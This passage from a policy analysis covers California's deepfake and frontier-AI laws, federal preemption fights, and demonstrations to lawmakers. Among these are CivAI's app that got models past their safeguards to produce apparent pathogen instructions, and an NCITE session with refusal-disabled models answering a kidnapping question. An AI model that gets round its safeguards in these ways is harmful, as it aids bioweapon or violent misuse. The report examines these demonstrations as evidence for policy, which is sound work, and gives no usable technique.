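- People who merely receive a fake can no longer sue. The person depicted can, as can candidates, campaign committees and election officials.
- Disclaimers on video can be much smaller, at 4 percent of the picture's height or width.
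- Online platforms are not liable.

The second change is a little odd, because it bans more speech, including flattering fakes that were legal before, to answer the complaint that the law favored some opinions. The law still singles out speech by its subject, so courts will probably examine it as strictly as they did the original. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the 2025 version, arguing that the Constitution protects parody even when people don't get the joke. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025) called it unclear whether the new satire exemption would be enough.

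AB 502 became more controversial after the briefing. It stalled in the Senate in September 2025 and did not move again until June 2026. In August 2026 the Assembly approved the final version 61 to 17, after a unanimous vote the year before. The bill had changed in the meantime, so the split vote doesn't show that members had become less worried about deepfakes, but it is not what one would expect if the briefing had won people over. The lawsuit explains the changes in the text much better than the briefing does.

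Two other California rules do not depend on AB 502. Political committees must disclose when they use AI to generate or substantially alter an ad. A 2019 law bans malicious, unlabeled fakes of candidates within 60 days of an election and exempts satire. It was due to expire in January 2027, but Newsom signed an extension, AB 686, on the same day as AB 502. The version legislators considered in June would have kept the law until 2031.

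Courts elsewhere have also been skeptical. Pluribus News reported in its story on the briefing that Montana had just become the 25th state with an election deepfake law. Jordan Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a political action committee accused of violating one such law, apparently Montana's, won a First Amendment ruling in federal court in September 2026.

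### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's other big argument over AI was about SB 1047, Senator Wiener's bill to make developers of frontier models take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in risky settings. He signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

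| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those whose models cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train | Those with annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish one and follow it |
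| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophic harm was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report on each new model |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Both bills protected employees who report dangers. They differ mainly in that SB 1047 set a safety standard that a court could enforce, while SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it, but faces a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks that plan. Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably call this too little, since such a fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. But nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model was too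 dangerous to release, and required disclosure at least gives regulators information to learn from.

Pluribus News mentioned the SB 1047 veto only as background to the Sacramento briefing, and its article shows no role for CivAI in that bill or in SB 53. The history of SB 53 also suggests that its disclosure rules had another source. At the time of the briefing, the bill contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing center. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July 2025, after an expert group that Newsom had convened recommended more transparency in a report that June.

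Staff would not have learned much about SB 53 from the demonstrations that Pluribus News described. People can clone a voice or fake a photograph with cheap tools that are far too small for either bill to cover. CivAI's newer demonstration, on biological attacks, is much closer to Wiener's concerns, but it is unclear whether the Sacramento audience saw it.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

While CivAI was briefing staff in Sacramento, the US House was considering the tax bill with the ten-year moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws. Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. State officials of both parties objected that Congress had no rules of its own to replace the states' laws.

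The moratorium would have applied to SB 53, which regulates only AI developers. Its effect on the deepfake laws is harder to judge. The House text exempted general laws that treat AI and other technology alike, and California's election laws cover media altered with any digital tool, including ordinary photo-editing software, so a state lawyer could have argued that they would survive. Section 230, an existing federal law, had already overridden AB 2655.

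The House passed the tax bill with the moratorium on May 22, 2025. Senators tried to soften the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. President Trump revived the effort that December with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

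In late 2026, states still had plenty of room to regulate AI, at least in elections. In September, Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. He warned that campaigns and AI developers also had to deal with outdated rules written for other problems.

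## Private demonstrations in Washington, 2025 and 2026

In Washington, CivAI's demonstrations shifted from fraud and fake news to biological weapons. Late in 2025, Lucas Hansen showed a reporter an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. TIME's January 2026 newsletter *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reported that CivAI had by then given "two dozen or so private demonstrations" of the app to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

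This kind of demonstration is much harder for an audience to judge. Assemblymember Lowenthal could tell whether a cloned voice sounded like his own, but a congressional aide who reads a laboratory procedure usually cannot tell whether it would work.

### What CivAI showed

Hansen's app got around the models' safeguards, and a user could click on any step to have the model explain it further.

Hansen had given States Newsroom a similar demonstration that August, using Claude Sonnet 4, then a current model. Gross (2025) reported in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* that Hansen said many people could already make a biological weapon, and that recreating a virus would still take laboratory equipment, rare materials and a lot of difficult work. He thought the main change was that AI gathers information scattered across scientific papers and explains it, in whatever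 language they speak, to people who could not have followed the originals.

CivAI also estimated that 30,000 people in the world could have recreated a dangerous virus in 2022, that AI had since raised the number to 200,000, and that it could reach 1.5 million in 2028. Gross does not report how CivAI calculated these figures, and they cannot be derived from the demonstration, which showed one model answering one request.

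### What the lobbyists had told Congress

Siddharth Hiregowdara told TIME about a meeting with senior staff at a congressional office that works on national security and intelligence. A major AI company's lobbyists had visited the office two weeks earlier. Hiregowdara said the demonstration shocked the staff because the lobbyists had told them that "they have guardrails preventing this kind of behavior."

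CivAI is the only source for this story. TIME does not name the office or the company, and it quotes nobody else who was in the room. The newsletter includes no other audience reaction, so the "alarm in Washington" in its headline is based on CivAI's recollection of one meeting.

If the story is accurate, a demonstration was the right way for CivAI to respond to the claim "Our safeguards prevent this." A single counterexample refutes a general claim like that, so the staff did not need a randomized trial.

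Whether the demonstrations contradicted the lobbyists depends on exactly what the lobbyists said. Hansen showed TIME two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AI companies had tightened the safeguards on their newer and more powerful ones. A lobbyist talking about the newest models may have been right. If the lobbyist worked for a third company, the failure of a Google or Anthropic model would not have contradicted the assurance. But Hansen could evidently still use the older models in late 2025, so presumably other people could too, and an office that heard only about the newest models would have had an incomplete picture.

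The companies treat their own safeguards as fallible. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around some of its safeguards, though it did not say they meant harm. To be accurate, a lobbyist would have had to tell the staff that safeguards make misuse harder but that some people will get past them.

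### Whether the instructions would have worked

TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not verify the instructions. Google said it could not verify the research because it had not been able to review it, and that an expert on such weapons would need to assess the prompts and answers. Anthropic had run "uplift trials," in which independent experts assess how much a model could help a novice create a pathogen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the company's threshold for danger in those trials.

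Hiregowdara replied that CivAI had shown the output to independent biologists and virologists, who found the steps "by and large correct." TIME did not name the experts or say how many there were. Anthropic was judging its own product against a threshold it had set. CivAI could let a government laboratory examine the full transcripts to strengthen its case without publishing anything dangerous.

Even then, instructions that are "by and large correct" could still contain errors. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all 20 right is only about 36 percent. A trained scientist would probably notice and fix a mistake, but a novice might not, and the model might repeat the error when asked about it.

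An uplift trial deals with this by measuring what people can do with and without a model. Some trials use only computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, 57 novices answered biology questions or did programming tasks. Such trials can show whether a model improves people's answers, but not whether those people would succeed in a laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous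 requests, so the conditions were fairly close to those of CivAI's app.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

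Over the trial's eight weeks, the participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. An aide watching a demonstration at a briefing is in the same position as the participants without AI.

These results count against the more alarming reading of CivAI's demonstration. Nearly all the participants failed, even though they had newer models than the ones Hansen showed TIME. CivAI's estimate of an almost sevenfold rise in capable people is also hard to reconcile with a 1.4-fold effect. Both could be right, because the trial tested novices, and AI may have helped more with people who already had some training, such as graduate students.

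Newer work has made the trial less reassuring. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and the researchers think a new trial could find more uplift.

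Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing it. Hiregowdara had told TIME that it was a misconception that AI cannot supply any. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, the low success rate in 2025 is weak evidence about the future. CivAI probably exaggerated what a beginner could do with the models of 2025, but the same demonstration with a late-2026 model would deserve more concern.

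### The surveillance demonstration

On September 1, 2026, POLITICO published "Own a gun? Go to church? Do yoga? AI can find out in seconds." On its press page, CivAI describes the story as being about its work with lawmakers on "the sobering realities of AI surveillance," without naming any lawmakers or bills.

Judging by the headline, the demonstration seems to have inferred private facts about people from existing data, much as the phishing demonstrations drew on LinkedIn profiles. An audience can check these inferences more easily than a laboratory procedure, because people know whether they own a gun. They may still be too impressed by a correct answer. Most members of Congress identify as Christian, so a program that guessed "goes to church" for every member would often be right. A fair test would also count wrong answers and compare the program with someone guessing from each member's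 party and district.

Much of this information was for sale long before AI, but AI reduces the work of compiling it. An analyst might need a day to assemble a profile of one person from purchase records, location data and social media, which limits how many people anyone can watch. Software that does it in seconds makes it practical to profile a whole town.

The main federal bill on the subject is the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it would close two loopholes. The first is in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. According to The Center Square, the agencies also sweep up Americans' emails, texts and calls, which agents can search without a warrant. The second lets the government buy sensitive data from commercial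 brokers.

Others were pressing Congress on surveillance before POLITICO's story appeared. In March, the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) urged lawmakers in a letter to take the opportunity the bill offered. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong protections for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

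The debate over Section 702 stalled that summer, and in October Brown was still calling on Congress to pass the reform bill (*Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, 2026). Congress has to reauthorize Section 702 by March 2027, and reformers can use that deadline in negotiations. The deadline will probably matter more to the bill than any demonstration.

### Gene synthesis screening

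Gene synthesis screening is the measure that best fits CivAI's biological demonstration, though it doesn't regulate AI. Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence requested and who the customer is. Because this check happens when someone tries to turn instructions into physical material, it helps whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a library.

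Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on January 29, the same month as TIME's newsletter. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make screening mandatory. CivAI had been showing its app around Congress in the preceding months, so the timing is compatible with the demonstrations having had some influence.

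Little else supports the idea. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists the bill's endorsers, which include a national commission on biotechnology and several DNA companies but not CivAI. Neither senator mentioned AI in the announcement. Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation mentioned AI, and that it also pointed to earlier bills and to actions by the Biden and Trump administrations. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

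Industry support makes sense because companies that pay to screen their orders compete with companies that don't, and a law would make them all pay for screening.

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the penalties but points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The policy would probably not apply to the novice in CivAI's scenario, who is unlikely to have a federal grant.

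The Cotton-Klobuchar bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A House bill on the same subject was introduced on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A narrower bill about screening standards, described in BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), passed the House in July. NTI wants Congress to merge the two broader bills and pass the result early in the next session. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

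### Frontier models and the alarm of September 2026

Congress has not passed a law giving the government broad authority over AI, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in mid-November. The White House's DNA policy imposes duties on suppliers and their customers, so it does not necessarily bind the developers whose models CivAI demonstrated.

The politics of frontier models had changed a good deal by then, for reasons that had little to do with private briefings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration began to accept more oversight in the spring, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks. It also reported, citing an anonymous source, that by August OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

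Members of Congress became much more alarmed in September. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, linked the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity, and quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency." But lawmakers returned from their recess that month with little consensus on whether or how to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

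In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. He wanted a law placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and said he had already put forward several bipartisan proposals. CivAI may have been among those experts, but as a senator from the home state of most leading AI companies, he had many other sources.

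### Other demonstrations for officials

Another biological demonstration had reached Washington before CivAI's. In 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen and received accurate instructions. According to the MIT Media Lab's website, he packed the unassembled components in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. A box of real components is harder to dismiss than text on a laptop, but it doesn't show that a beginner could assemble them.

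Congress had seen demonstrations before CivAI's tour. In February 2025, research groups from 14 universities took part in the Center for AI Policy's exhibition. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and congressional staff tried tools that designed viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drones' locations.

The best-documented event was a closed-door session in April 2026, to which the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members. Researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism research center backed by the Department of Homeland Security, let members question AI models directly. Some of the models would answer anything because their refusal mechanism had been disabled.

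Several members then spoke to POLITICO, and the House Committee on Homeland Security republished the story as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds." August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary." Andy Ogles of Tennessee was struck by how easily anyone could get most of the tools. All three are Republicans. Because they spoke under their own names, they are much better evidence of an audience's reaction than Hiregowdara's anonymous staffers.

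NCITE's demonstration also suggests different laws from CivAI's. CivAI showed TIME closed models whose safeguards had failed, and a legislator could respond by requiring companies to test and improve those safeguards. That would do nothing about a model that runs on a private computer and has already had its refusal mechanism removed. For such models, the options are to restrict the release of open weights, as CivAI urged in its August op-ed, or to make the later steps of an attack harder, as DNA screening does.
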